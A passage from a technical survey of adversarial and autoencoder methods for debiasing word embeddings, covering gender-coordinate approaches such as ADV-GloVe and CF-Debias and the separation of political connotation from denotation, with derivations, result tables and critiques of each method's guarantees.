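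Researchers disagree about how much gender information a single direction can capture. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) found roughly one important gender direction in vectors trained on Wikipedia, and any others looked much like random directions. Kresin and colleagues removed principal components of the gender pairs one at a time from three kinds of embedding. Removing the first alone brought the average projection of neutral words on the gender direction close to zero. WEAT scores responded slowly and erratically, and sometimes rose again as they removed more components. Each additional removal also moved the vectors further from their original positions and tended to change more of their nearest neighbours.

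These findings are consistent with each other if definitional gender and stereotypes have different geometry. The difference between *he* and *she* lies largely along one line, while *nurse* and *receptionist* resemble each other in many ways unrelated to that line. A rotation can isolate the line but can't combine those other similarities into one dimension. The main technical reason to use an autoencoder is that, as a neural network, it can combine signals from many directions into one number and, when decoding, use that number to change different words in different ways.

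### Splitting existing vectors

An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that turns a vector into a new representation and a decoder that reconstructs the vector from it. In the 2022 method, the encoder turns each 300-dimensional GloVe vector w into 299 coordinates m and one gender coordinate t.

1. The encoder and decoder first learn to reproduce the original vectors.
2. With the encoder fixed, a new classifier learns to label words as male, female or neutral from m alone.
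3. The classifier joins a list of all the classifiers so far. The encoder and decoder then train again, this time also to confuse every classifier on the list.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for 30 rounds.

The repetition is a response to Elazar and Goldberg's finding that new attackers can recover an attribute that the training adversary misses. Each new classifier acts as such an attacker, and the encoder then learns to defeat it while still defeating the earlier ones. Keeping the old classifiers also discourages the encoder from returning to a representation from which one of them could recover the attribute.

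The encoder and decoder minimise

L = λ_R L_R + λ_G L_G + λ_A L_A,

with weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 before normalisation. Gaci and colleagues chose these by hand. The reconstruction loss preserves meaning:

L_R = Σ ‖D(m, t) − w‖²,

where D is the decoder and the sum runs over all the training words. The gender loss sets targets for the reserved coordinate:

L_G = Σ (t − 1)² (masculine words) + Σ (t + 1)² (feminine words) + Σ t² (neutral words).

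The adversarial loss is low when the classifiers are maximally unsure:

L_A = KL( Σ softmax(C_j(m)) ‖ u ).

The sum runs over the classifiers C_j trained so far. Softmax turns each classifier's scores into three probabilities, and u gives each label a probability of 1/3. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a single classifier with output p, the divergence equals ln 3 minus the entropy of p, so minimising it maximises the entropy, as in Roy and Boddeti's method.

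The training set had 223 masculine, 223 feminine and 1,031 neutral words. A classifier with no information would ordinarily output the base rates, about 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70, instead of the uniform target. The classifiers' own loss weights the classes, presumably to correct for this imbalance. If the weights make the three classes count equally, an uninformed classifier outputs 1/3 for each.

After training, the program sets t to 0 for every word that should be neutral and runs the decoder, which returns a vector in the original 300-dimensional space, so existing software can use the result without changes. Gaci and colleagues used dictionaries to choose the words. A word keeps its gender if any dictionary's definition of it contains a gendered word such as *man*, *he* or *mother*, as they expect for *beard* and *pregnant*, and the program neutralises the rest. The rule is easy to apply to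 a large vocabulary, but a single definition that mentions a woman exempts a word, and Gaci and colleagues do not explain what happens to names and other tokens that dictionaries leave out.

### The reported results

On SemBias, the debiased vectors, called ADV-GloVe, selected the definitional pair 95.45% of the time, up from 80.22% for GloVe, and the stereotyped pair 0.91% of the time, down from 10.91%. On the forty harder items, they selected the definitional pair every time. The next-best method in the comparison, which pushes apart words that are close only because of a stereotype, selected the definitional pair 92.73% of the time on the full set and 97.5% on the forty items.

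GN-GloVe was not in that comparison because Gaci and colleagues considered only methods that modify existing vectors. Its published score is higher on the full set (97.7%) but lower on the forty harder items (75%), though published SemBias scores do not always agree even for the same method. The forty items are the better test because 20 of the 22 definitional pairs in SemBias supplied seed words for the gendered lists, so in most of the full set's items the method was explicitly trained to put the two words of the definitional pair at +1 and −1.

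Word-similarity scores rose on all five tests. The largest gain was on WordSim-353, from 61.12 to 65.68, and the others ranged from 0.15 to 2.01 points. The largest gain is surprising for a method that removes information, and the autoencoder itself may have contributed. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* included a control, an autoencoder with no debiasing terms. Passing GloVe through it raised the SemBias score from 80.2% to 82.7% and moved similarity scores in both directions, for example from 75.3 to 77.1 on one test and from 73.0 to 71.9 on another. The 2022 paper has no such control, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing gender.

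ADV-GloVe reduced the WinoBias gap from 24.19 to 20.0, measured with a newer coreference system than the one in the GN-GloVe tests. Performance on ordinary text hardly changed, from 71.99 to 71.70. The competing method's gap was 20.47, too close to ADV-GloVe's to show which is better. Gaci and colleagues acknowledged that a large gap remained and that the coreference system's training text may be partly responsible.

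### What the losses reward

The adversarial loss, as printed, has a loophole. It adds the classifiers' outputs together before comparing them with the uniform distribution, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose there are two classifiers, and that for every feminine word their probabilities for male, female and neutral are

(1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/6, 1/3).

Dividing the sum by the number of classifiers gives an average of exactly (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the loss is zero. If the outputs are swapped for masculine words, either classifier still reveals each word's gender, one directly and one in reverse. Calculating a separate divergence for each classifier would give 0.087 for each, and training would keep changing m. The equation may just be loose notation for that calculation, in which case the problem is only in the notation.

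The three labels create a different difficulty, because to make the classifiers unsure between all of them, m must hide whether a word is gendered at all, not only which gender it has. Most gendered words refer to people and most common neutral words do not, so a classifier can do quite well just by detecting words about people. Hiding that distinction means hiding part of the words' meaning. If the adversary only had to tell masculine from feminine words, m would have less need to hide this information.

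Stereotyped words seem to play no part in this training. The neutral list comes from *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, for which two annotators selected words from the 3,000 most frequent in English. That paper lists 166 stereotyped professions separately, and Gaci and colleagues do not mention training on them. If a word like *nurse* were on the neutral list, its correct label would be "neutral", and the classifiers would learn to disregard its female lean. Either way, no classifier learns to distinguish *nurse* from *captain*. The encoder will remove the signs of gender that *nurse* shares with *mother* or *waitress*, but the training does not directly push it to remove those that *nurse* shares only with *receptionist*.

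The reconstruction loss can even protect a stereotype. Suppose training works perfectly for a neutral word, so that its gender coordinate is 0 and the decoder reproduces the original vector:

t = 0 and D(m, t) = w.

Because t is already 0, debiasing by setting it to 0 changes nothing, and the decoder returns the original vector w with any stereotype intact. The stereotype must have been stored in m, because the decoder had no other source. For *nurse*, then, L_R rewards keeping the stereotype in m, L_G rewards keeping it out of t, and only the classifiers work against this.

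The method works better when the encoder does not treat *nurse* as neutral. If *nurse* was not used in training, the encoder might give it a t of −0.4 because it resembles feminine words. Setting t to 0 then changes the decoded vector and removes some of the feminine association. This is probably how the method lowered the rate of stereotyped choices on SemBias, but the paper gives no values of t for stereotyped words to confirm this. GN-GloVe avoids the conflict by leaving t free for neutral words, so training on co-occurrence counts can store a stereotype in t.

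The biggest omission is a test with a new attacker. The algorithm ends by retraining the encoder and decoder against the thirtieth classifier, and no new classifier is then trained to check the result. Gaci and colleagues don't report an attacker's accuracy on m or on the decoded vectors, which are what people would actually use. SemBias doesn't test this either, because it measures only how word pairs line up with *he* − *she*. A good result isn't safe to assume, because *PASS* (2025) tested several other adversarial methods for hiding private attributes, and in each case a new classifier recovered much more private information than the one used in training. The 2022 paper itself ends by warning against trusting debiasing methods to remove gender bias completely.

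### For and against a reserved dimension

A reserved dimension is useful even if some gender information remains elsewhere. An ordinary autoencoder can't both hide gender in its representation and reconstruct gendered words from it. With a separate coordinate, the decoder can get a word's gender from t, so m doesn't need to contain it. *Mother* and *father* could share the same m and differ only in t. This argument holds for definitional words, for which t has the right value, but it fails for *nurse* whenever t is close to 0.

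The separate coordinate also lets users decide later whether to keep gender, and shows the decision for each word as a number. But the other 299 coordinates can still contain gender even when this one captures it perfectly, as the clustering test on GN-GloVe showed, so a neat value of t is not evidence about m.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) includes a more direct check of this kind of separation. An autoencoder learned to encode images of the digits 0–4 in the top half of its representation and 5–9 in the bottom half. Separate decoders were then trained to reconstruct all the digits from one half alone, without affecting the encoder. The bottom half represented only the digits 5–9. The equivalent check for word vectors would be to train new classifiers on m to predict the gender lean of stereotyped words.

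*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) later applied this design to language models. It reserves some neurons for named concepts and trains the rest against a classifier to remove information about those concepts. The classifier is linear, so even if it failed completely, that would show only that linear classifiers can't recover the concepts from those neurons.

In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) reduced gender to one number in seven language models, including versions of BERT and LLaMA. They calculated how each model's weights would change if it learned to predict the right pronoun after a name, then trained an encoder and decoder to pass that information through a single number. *He* and *she* ended up near +1 and −1. Words unrelated to gender mostly landed near 0, although the encoder had not seen any in training. This suggests that a scale can develop a neutral middle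 without training targets for neutral words, but it does not show that the number contains all of a model's gender information.

A single scale also limits which attributes the method can handle, because three or more groups have no natural order on a line. GN-GloVe and ADV-GloVe both treat gender as binary, with neutral words in the middle, and Gaci and colleagues left non-binary gender, race and religion to future work. Drechsel and Herbold trained a separate number for each pair of racial groups, but the one meant to distinguish Black from White often behaved more like one that distinguishes White from everyone else.

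## Can a word be neutralised by averaging it with its opposite-gender version?

Gaci and colleagues' method neutralises *nurse* by setting its gender coordinate to zero, which changes nothing if the encoder has already set it to zero. Another approach is to construct a female-leaning and a male-leaning version of the word and take the point halfway between them. *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method based on this idea, called CF-Debias. The second version is the counterfactual ("CF"), an estimate of the vector *nurse* would have if its gender lean were reversed and everything else about it stayed the same.

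They objected that hard debiasing can remove meaning as well as gender, because it subtracts a word's component along an estimated gender direction that can contain some semantic content. Averaging a word with its opposite-gender version should cancel only what differs between the two.

### Splitting the vector into two codes

CF-Debias starts from existing 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. An encoder turns each vector w into a semantic code m of 295 numbers and a gender code t of five, and a decoder D learns to reconstruct w from both. Three more losses control what information goes into each code.

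One of them uses pairs of gendered words. The encoder processes *king* and *queen* together, and training reduces

Σ ‖m(king) − m(queen)‖² (all pairs).

This is lowest when the two words in every pair have the same semantic code. No classifier could then use m to tell *king* from *queen*. That is a stronger guarantee than an adversary can provide, but it covers only the 143 pairs used in training, and not words without a partner, such as *nurse*.

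The rule also assumes that partners differ only in gender. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (2021) distinguishes pure gender pairs such as *he*/*she* from pairs such as *bride*/*bridegroom*, which carry a lot of other information. Partners may not share all of that information. For example, *grandfather* is also a verb meaning to exempt from a new rule, and *grandmother* is not. If the two words have the same m, only the gender code t can carry this sense to the decoder, so either t stores something other than gender or the vector loses the sense.

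A second loss trains a classifier to predict from t the probability that a word is masculine. On 53 held-out pairs, it correctly classified 84.9% of the masculine words and 88.7% of the feminine ones. Neutral words have no label in this loss, so the encoder can give *nurse* a feminine gender code without penalty, and apparently it does. Shin and colleagues list 18 test words, mostly occupations such as *programmer* and *secretary*, and the classifier assigned the stereotyped gender to all of them except *athlete*. The list is short and hand-picked, and it includes the names *John* and *Mary*, but it is some evidence that the gender code captures stereotypes.

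### What the adversary's failure guarantees

The third loss involves an adversary of an unusual kind. Instead of predicting a label, a network called the generator tries to produce the whole gender code from the semantic code. Its loss is the squared error

Σ ‖C(m) − t‖² (all words),

where C(m) is its output. A gradient reversal layer makes the encoder change m so that this error rises. Since the generator needs no labels, it can train on the whole vocabulary, including stereotyped words such as *nurse*.

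To see what the encoder can achieve, suppose t is a single number. For a given semantic code, the guess with the lowest squared error is the average of t over all words with that code, written E(t | m). A generator that always makes this guess has an average loss of

Var(t) − Var( E(t | m) ).

The encoder can raise this to at most Var(t) by changing m. It reaches that maximum exactly when E(t | m), the average gender code given the semantic code m, is the same for every m. The same argument applies to each of the five numbers.

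This is weaker than independence, because distributions with the same average can differ in other ways. Suppose there are two equally common semantic codes, A and B. Among words with code A, a third have t = 2 and two thirds have t = −1. Among words with code B, two thirds have t = 1 and a third have t = −2. Both averages are zero, so the generator's best output is always zero. But if positive values mean masculine, an attacker who guesses "feminine" for A and "masculine" for B is right two thirds of the time.

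Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization*, proved the general point for adversaries that predict a continuous attribute by squared error. In one of their examples, one variable reveals the exact square of another but nothing about its sign. The best prediction of the second variable is zero whatever the value of the first, so the adversary detects no dependence. They proposed an adversary that also transforms the attribute, so it could learn to predict the square. The problem would not arise with a yes/no label, because its average determines its whole distribution.

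The generator also protects only against recovering information in the gender code t. If the encoder gives a stereotyped word a neutral gender code, the generator cannot detect the stereotype, which can stay in the semantic code m. Shin and colleagues tested whether the gender code contains gender but did not report whether a new attacker could recover gender from the semantic code.

### Flipping the gender code

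Once the codes are separate, training shifts gradually to the counterfactual. Another network learns to turn each neutral word's gender code t into a flipped code t′, while the encoder, decoder and classifier stay fixed. If P(t) is the classifier's probability of "masculine", this network reduces a weighted sum of

(P(t′) − (1 − P(t)))² and ‖t′ − t‖².

The first term pushes the prediction towards its opposite, so a word that scores 0.2 should score 0.8 after the flip. The second keeps the change small. The program then decodes both versions, ŵ = D(m, t) and ŵ′ = D(m, t′), and replaces the word's vector with their midpoint, (ŵ + ŵ′)/2. Words on the masculine and feminine lists keep their ordinary reconstructions.

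Here is an example with invented numbers. Let *nurse* have the semantic code (1, 0.5) and the gender code −0.5, which the classifier scores as 0.2. The flipped code is 0.5, with a score of 0.8. Suppose that the decoder turns a semantic code (a, c) and a gender code t into the vector (a + 0.6t, 0.8t, c). Then

- the original version is (0.7, −0.4, 0.5),
- the counterfactual version is (1.3, 0.4, 0.5),
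- the midpoint is (1, 0, 0.5).

In this example, changing t moves a word along the direction g = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Hard debiasing would subtract the component of *nurse* along g, which is 0.1, and get (0.64, −0.48, 0.5) before rescaling. The result differs from the midpoint because part of the word's meaning, the number a, also points partly along g, and the projection removes this overlap, which the midpoint keeps. As a result, the midpoint still has a component of 0.6 along g, so CF-Debias does not guarantee zero projection.

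CF-Debias and hard debiasing give the same result when meaning and gender are perpendicular. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021), a study of grammar in the language model BERT, creates counterfactual vectors by reversing the sign of a vector's component along each relevant direction, which produces a mirror image. For a single direction g of length 1, the mirror image of w is w − 2(w · g)g. The average of w and its mirror image is w − (w · g)g, the projection that hard debiasing uses. Any advantage of CF-Debias must therefore come from how its encoder and decoder separate gender from meaning.

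Averaging also keeps whatever the two versions share. In the example, the third coordinate stays at 0.5, so an attacker can still use any stereotype stored there.

### Keeping the shift on course

The real decoder is a neural network, so a change in t might alter more than gender. Shin and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. The linear version computes v, the average difference between the reconstructed masculine and feminine words of each pair, and adds the loss

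−Σ |v · (ŵ − ŵ′)| (neutral words).

This favours shifts along v. It also favours long shifts, because the dot product grows with length and only the penalty on ‖t′ − t‖² limits it.

A single average may describe gender poorly if pairs such as *king*/*queen* and *actor*/*actress* differ in different ways. The kernel version therefore compares each word's shift with the difference between the words in each pair. It does this with a kernel, here a function that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The loss is lower for shifts that fit the main patterns among the pair differences, so a shift can follow a curved structure that no single direction describes.

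Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) had already tried a simpler kind of averaging in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*. They learned a rotation that approximately maps science words onto arts words, then averaged every vector with its rotated copy. The WEAT effect size linking science with men and arts with women fell from 1.30 to 0.10 in one set of embeddings, but only from 1.28 to 1.08 in GloVe. In both sets, a clustering algorithm could still separate the science words from the arts words at least 96% of the time. This is weak evidence of leftover gender, because the two groups also differ in meaning.

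A counterfactual vector is hard to check because English has no opposite-gender word for *nurse* to compare it with. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) describes a partial check. It used a model trained on 15,000 labelled examples to switch the gender lean of GloVe vectors, then searched 150,000 real words for the one nearest to each new vector. The results looked sensible, but only for a selection of words with an obvious gender lean. Researchers can also change the text before training. *It's All in the Name*, by Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, studied methods that swap gendered words in a copy of the corpus, so that the vectors come from sentences of both kinds. These methods and projection both reduced direct bias and did well on tests of embedding quality, but swapping requires training the vectors again.

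### Results in three languages

Shin and colleagues ran SemBias in English and translated it into Spanish and Korean, correcting the translations by hand. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of items for which the definitional pair ranked first (higher is better), and the second is the percentage for which the stereotyped pair ranked first (lower is better).

| Vectors | English | Spanish | Korean |
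|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.2 / 10.9 | 71.0 / 17.4 | 80.4 / 7.5 |
| Hard debiasing | 88.0 / 8.4 | 41.8 / 27.6 | 41.4 / 15.3 |
| CF-Debias, no alignment | 98.2 / 0.7 | 78.9 / 3.8 | 83.0 / 2.4 |
| CF-Debias, linear | 100 / 0 | 69.3 / 9.1 | 85.1 / 2.4 |
| CF-Debias, kernel | 92.0 / 3.4 | 80.4 / 6.7 | 84.3 / 2.1 |

The linear version's perfect English score includes the forty harder items, but these use only two definitional pairs, each set against the same 20 stereotyped pairs. The test is also close to the linear version's training objective, since SemBias compares word pairs with *he* − *she* and the loss pushes shifts towards an average of such differences. The kernel version was right on 62.5% of the harder items, picking the definitional pair barely more often than the original vectors did (57.5%).

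In Spanish, the linear version chose definitional pairs slightly less often than the original vectors. Spanish has separate masculine and feminine words for many occupations, such as *enfermero* and *enfermera* for *nurse*, so translating a stereotyped pair can produce two words that differ in gender by definition. All three versions still reduced stereotyped choices in both languages.

In a more direct test, 18 people rated 84 analogies, such as "man is to woman as boss is to what?", completed with different sets of vectors. They scored each analogy on whether it was free of gender bias and whether it made sense, with higher scores being better on both.

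| Vectors | Free of gender bias | Semantic validity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.447 | 0.875 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.491 | 0.652 |
| CF-Debias, linear | 0.644 | 0.683 |
| CF-Debias, kernel | 0.615 | 0.744 |

Both versions of CF-Debias made the analogies less biased but clearly less meaningful. Some of the loss of meaning may be an artefact, because people can easily see the relationship in a stereotyped analogy such as "man is to woman as boss is to secretary". CF-Debias's advantage over simpler methods is less clear, because a method that estimates gender from common first names and subtracts it scored 0.610 for freedom from bias and 0.761 for validity, almost the same as the kernel version.

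The losses were much smaller in three standard tasks: labelling parts of speech, grouping words into phrases and recognising names. In part-of-speech labelling, the F1 score fell by 0.12% with the kernel version, 0.29% with the linear version and 0.66% with hard debiasing. In the other two tasks, no version of CF-Debias lost more than 0.002%. These tasks are less sensitive to lost meaning than the analogies, because a program can label *nurse* as a noun with little information about what the word means.

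### Preserving gender without an adversary

Shin and colleagues took much of their framework from *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, in which Kaneko and Bollegala trained an autoencoder without an adversary. Its encoder produces the debiased vector directly, with no separate gender code. Kaneko and Bollegala wanted to keep the association of *beard* with masculine words and *bikini* with feminine ones but remove the association of *nurse* with feminine words, so they used four word lists, one of them for stereotyped professions.

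Two small networks learn to score how feminine and how masculine each debiased vector is, and the encoder learns to keep those scores accurate. For neutral and stereotyped words, another loss penalises the squared component along the gender direction, much as in GN-GloVe. The decoder learns to reconstruct the original vector from the debiased one, and the reconstruction loss has 10,000 times the weight of each other loss.

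The reconstruction loss can preserve a stereotype, as it can in Gaci and colleagues' method. Here the debiased vector itself has to contain the stereotype, and an attacker could recover it by running the decoder. CF-Debias at least allows the stereotype to be encoded in the gender code instead, then removes it by averaging.

The debiasing losses added little to what the autoencoder did by itself. On SemBias, the full method chose the definitional pair 84.3% of the time and the stereotyped pair 8.0% of the time, compared with 82.7% and 8.2% for the plain autoencoder. Similarity scores fell on five of six tests, by at most 2.6 points. Kaneko and Bollegala noticed that these tests contain stereotypes. In one, people had rated *sexy* as more similar to *lady* and *girl* than to *man* and *guy*. When they added opposite-gender copies of such word pairs with the same ratings, the scores changed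 only slightly.

Shin and colleagues got their best SemBias result by applying the method to GN-GloVe vectors, selecting the definitional pair 98.4% of the time. But in their human test, analogies from these vectors scored only 0.328 for freedom from bias and 0.421 for validity, both the lowest of any vectors tested, including the original GloVe.

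## Can political connotation be separated from what a word refers to?

*Estate tax* and *death tax* name the same tax, but in American politics the second phrase suggests a Republican speaker. Webson and colleagues define a word's denotation as what it refers to, and its connotation as whatever else it conveys, such as the speaker's politics. They used adversaries to split each word's vector into two, one for denotation and one for connotation.

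The distinction between what a word refers to and what it connotes goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege. "Undocumented workers are undocumented workers" and "Undocumented workers are illegal aliens" are true in the same circumstances but differ in meaning. Word vectors mix reference and connotation. In word2vec vectors trained on news, the neighbours of *government-run healthcare* and *economic stimulus* grouped by party about as strongly as by policy. A search engine that uses such vectors could return mostly right-leaning articles for a right-leaning query.

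### Two encoders with opposite goals

From an original vector w, one encoder computes a denotation vector d and the other a connotation vector c. Each encoder trains with two classifiers, called probes. One predicts the label that the new vector should keep, and the other is an adversary that predicts the label it should lose. Labels belong to whole sentences, so the probes receive the average of the new vectors for the words in a sentence. The denotation encoder learns by reducing

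σ(denotation probe's log loss) + σ(KL(p ‖ u)),

where p is the adversary's predicted distribution over the parties, u is the uniform distribution and σ is the logistic function, which keeps either term from exceeding 1. As in Gaci and colleagues' method, the second term is lowest when the adversary is maximally unsure. The connotation encoder has the mirror image of this loss.

With these losses alone, an encoder could discard everything that the probes do not test. All the words used in debates on one bill could share a single denotation vector, for example. Webson and colleagues confirmed that the encoders do keep only predictive features of this kind unless training also includes a reconstruction term,

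1 − cos(R(d, c), w),

where R is a linear layer that tries to rebuild the original vector from the two new ones.

R receives both vectors, so this term ensures only that the content survives in at least one of them. Any meaning that neither probe tests can therefore end up in c instead of d. Simai and colleagues use a stricter design, in which the decoder receives the erased vector and the value of the attribute. That value carries no other information, so everything else the decoder needs must be in the erased vector.

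With a one-layer or purely linear adversary, training settled before most of the unwanted information was gone, so the four-layer network mentioned earlier could still predict party leaning. Webson and colleagues therefore used four layers for all their classifiers. That does not show that four layers are enough, and they report no accuracy for a newly trained attacker on the final vectors.

### What stands in for denotation

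One source of text was speeches in the US Congress from 1981 to 2011, with the speaker's party as the connotation label. To label denotation, a program searched the speeches for the titles of bills. If a bill was mentioned at least three times in a session, the program assigned that bill to each speech that mentioned it and to the next three speeches. This gave about 382,000 sentences, labelled with one of 1,029 bills or one of 41 policy topics. Both denotation labels are rough, because a debate can change subject within three speeches and the topic "taxation" does not distinguish an estate tax from an income tax.

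Two larger collections, 5.7 million sentences from Congress and 3.2 million from partisan news sites, had no denotation labels. For the news sentences, the connotation label was the publisher's leaning (left, centre or right). In both collections, the denotation probe predicted neighbouring words, as word2vec itself does. Webson and colleagues reasoned that the original vectors contain the whole meaning, so whatever the party labels do not explain must be denotation, though they admit that this "feels a bit backward".

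This substitute also works against the adversary. If *death tax* mostly appears among other words Republicans favour, predicting its neighbours requires some of the same information the adversary is meant to remove.

### Neighbours and euphemisms

To test the vectors, Webson and colleagues took words that one side used more than 70% of the time and found each word's ten nearest neighbours. They then measured how many neighbours had the same denotation label as the word, and how many had the same political label. A word's label was the bill, topic or party that used it most. These are the results for the denotation vectors:

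| Training text | Same bill or topic, before and after | Same political side, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, bill labels | 0.19 → 0.28 | 0.76 → 0.65 |
| Congress, topic labels | 0.35 → 0.53 | 0.76 → 0.59 |
| Congress, no denotation labels | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.71 → 0.71 |
| News, no denotation labels | not measured | 0.66 → 0.40 |

With labels, a word's neighbours among the denotation vectors shared its topic more often and its party less often. The connotation vectors showed the opposite change, and a larger one. With topic labels, 98% of a word's neighbours among them shared its party and only 7% shared its topic.

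Without denotation labels, the denotation vectors for Congress did not change on either measure. Webson and colleagues attribute this to the missing labels, but the news vectors also lacked them, and their political grouping fell the most. Perhaps the balance between predicting neighbouring words and defeating the adversary differed between the two collections.

A second test used pairs of political euphemisms, many of them from a leaked 2006 report that advised Republicans on wording. The phrases in each pair should become more similar in denotation and less similar in connotation. With bill labels, the cosine between the denotation vectors of *estate tax* and *death tax* rose from 0.89 to 0.94, while the cosine between their connotation vectors dropped to 0.13.

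Other pairs moved the wrong way. With topic labels, *undocumented workers* and *illegal aliens* became less similar in denotation (0.81 to 0.72) and more similar in connotation (0.81 to 0.95). This may be because only about 2,200 sentences were labelled "immigration", compared with 46,000 labelled "health". In the unlabelled speeches, all 13 pairs moved apart in connotation, but eight also moved apart in denotation. The largest of these errors was for *tax expenditures* and *spending programs*, whose similarity in denotation fell from 0.93 to 0.76. The news vectors did better, with ten of eleven pairs counted as correct on each measure, although three of the ten denotation changes rounded to zero. The original cosines for these pairs were between 0.89 and 0.99, so they had little room to rise.

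### The search test

For a practical test, Webson and colleagues used the news vectors in a search engine. They started from twelve election issues, found left- and right-leaning phrases related to each, and collected 410 queries from Bing's suggestions. A keyword method picked 5,000 articles per query, and a neural network then ranked them using one of three sets of vectors.

| Vectors | Diversity of sources (α-nDCG at 100) | Share of top ten results that were relevant |
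|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.915 | 0.78 |
| Denotation | 0.944 | 0.37 |
| Connotation | 0.914 | 0.64 |

The diversity score is higher when sources of different leanings are evenly mixed throughout the top 100 results. For right-leaning queries, the original vectors gave 57% of results from right-leaning sources, whereas the denotation vectors gave an almost even balance.

The relevance figures come from only ten queries, whose results the team labelled by hand without knowing which vectors had produced them. Still, the drop from 78 relevant articles in 100 to 37 is large, and it makes the gain in diversity harder to interpret. Irrelevant articles count towards diversity as much as relevant ones, so a random selection from a politically balanced pool would also score well.

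Webson and colleagues suggest that real denotation labels would improve these numbers. The congressional results support this, since subject grouping improved only with labels. But missing labels can't fully explain the denotation vectors' weaker results, because the original vectors had no labels either and 78% of their results were relevant. Even the connotation vectors, which were trained to remove denotation, did far better than the denotation vectors. Some content that matters for relevance was evidently lost from the denotation vectors but kept in the connotation vectors, which the reconstruction term allows.

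The publisher labels may also have contributed. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) tested their classifier only on outlets absent from its training data, because otherwise it could learn to recognise the outlet instead of the ideology. Webson and colleagues had a similar problem with their "right-center" category, which foreign-policy phrases dominated because the magazine *Foreign Affairs* had that label. They merged the category with "right", but an adversary trained on such labels can still push the encoder to remove an outlet's subject matter along with its politics. They ran the search test only on the news vectors, and repeating it with bill-labelled vectors would help separate these explanations.

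### Other work on politics, race and religion

Guo, Hwa and colleagues (2020), in *Inflating Topic Relevance with Ideology*, used gradient reversal to hide political affiliation while a classifier learned whether tweets were about immigration or gun control. They selected the training tweets by keyword, and some keywords were partisan. When the gun-control tweets were selected with liberal-leaning keywords, hiding affiliation raised precision from 0.79 to 0.87 for the language model BERT but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.31 for a network built on GloVe vectors. The GloVe network's bias toward liberal tweets barely changed, with the log odds of retrieving them rather than conservative tweets falling from 0.82 to 0.77. Removing an attribute can improve a classifier, as it did for BERT, when the attribute is a misleading clue in the training data.

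Political leaning, like gender, can be given its own dimension in a word embedding. In *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained word vectors on over a million tweets, mostly by politicians, with one coordinate reserved for political leaning and an adversary to remove it from the others. The reserved coordinate predicted a politician's party with 99.3% accuracy, but a new classifier could still predict the party from the other coordinates with 81.1% accuracy. That figure was 89.9% when they trained with the reserved coordinate but no adversary, and 83.9% for ordinary skip-gram vectors. On accounts that were not in the training data, the adversary made almost no difference (65.5% with it and 66.2% without), so part of its effect may have been to hide which politician was tweeting. Xiao and colleagues also concluded that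 forcing the other coordinates to be neutral made it harder to preserve accurate meaning.

Experiments on race mostly use tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English, so they remove evidence of dialect directly and of race only indirectly. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) found that two existing non-adversarial methods cut an attacker's accuracy at identifying the dialect label from 88.0% to 53.7%, where chance is 50%, while accuracy at judging a tweet's sentiment fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, got worse results from the same two methods. On fine-tuned BERT vectors, every earlier method they tested, including an adversarial one, left the attacker at least 12 points above chance. They used different vectors and reported the best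 of several attackers, which makes their test harder to pass.

Removing dialect may have preserved sentiment information so well in the first experiment because the data were balanced, with equal shares of happy and sad tweets in each dialect. Akbari and colleagues changed the proportions so that 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Removing dialect then reduced sentiment accuracy more, and the loss grew with the imbalance.

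Recent work on language models suggests that race and religion are harder to remove than gender. Drechsel and Herbold found that no method they compared significantly reduced racial or religious bias on a sentence version of WEAT. Some of the words are ambiguous: *Christian* can be a religious label or a first name, and *black* and *white* are also colours. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), projecting out a race subspace in the language model Gemma reduced a bias score for admissions decisions by 80.8%. In hiring, both this projection and a random one made the model reject every applicant, so the intervention had evidently damaged more than information about race. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) had more success without an adversary or a projection. It combined counterfactual training text with prompts in several languages,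 which reduced racial and religious bias more than methods that used one language.

### When the attribute is part of the meaning

A dictionary can help decide which words should keep their gender information, but there is no equivalent for political leaning, and words can lean towards a party for different reasons. Xiao and colleagues found that *#va10*, a hashtag for a congressional district in Virginia, was among the most conservative in their data, partly because local Republicans had used it for a forum. Removing that association would not change what the hashtag means. *Pro-life* and *pro-choice* lean to opposite sides because they name opposite positions on abortion, so a vector that represents the position accurately will usually reveal the party too.

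Even the two words in a euphemism pair do not always have the same denotation. For example, *waterboarding* is paired with *interrogation*, but waterboarding is only one method of interrogation. Their denotation similarity fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.86, and this counted as a mistake in the test, although a good denotation vector should keep the two words apart.

The attitude a word expresses is sometimes only connotation and sometimes part of what the sentence claims. Webson and colleagues point out that calling someone an "undocumented immigrant" or an "illegal alien" makes the same factual claim, whereas "the cafe is great" and "the cafe is terrible" make different ones. A method that removed every positive or negative association would lose the difference between "great" and "terrible". Simai and colleagues' guarantees do not cover such cases, because they assume that the attribute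 is independent of everything worth keeping.

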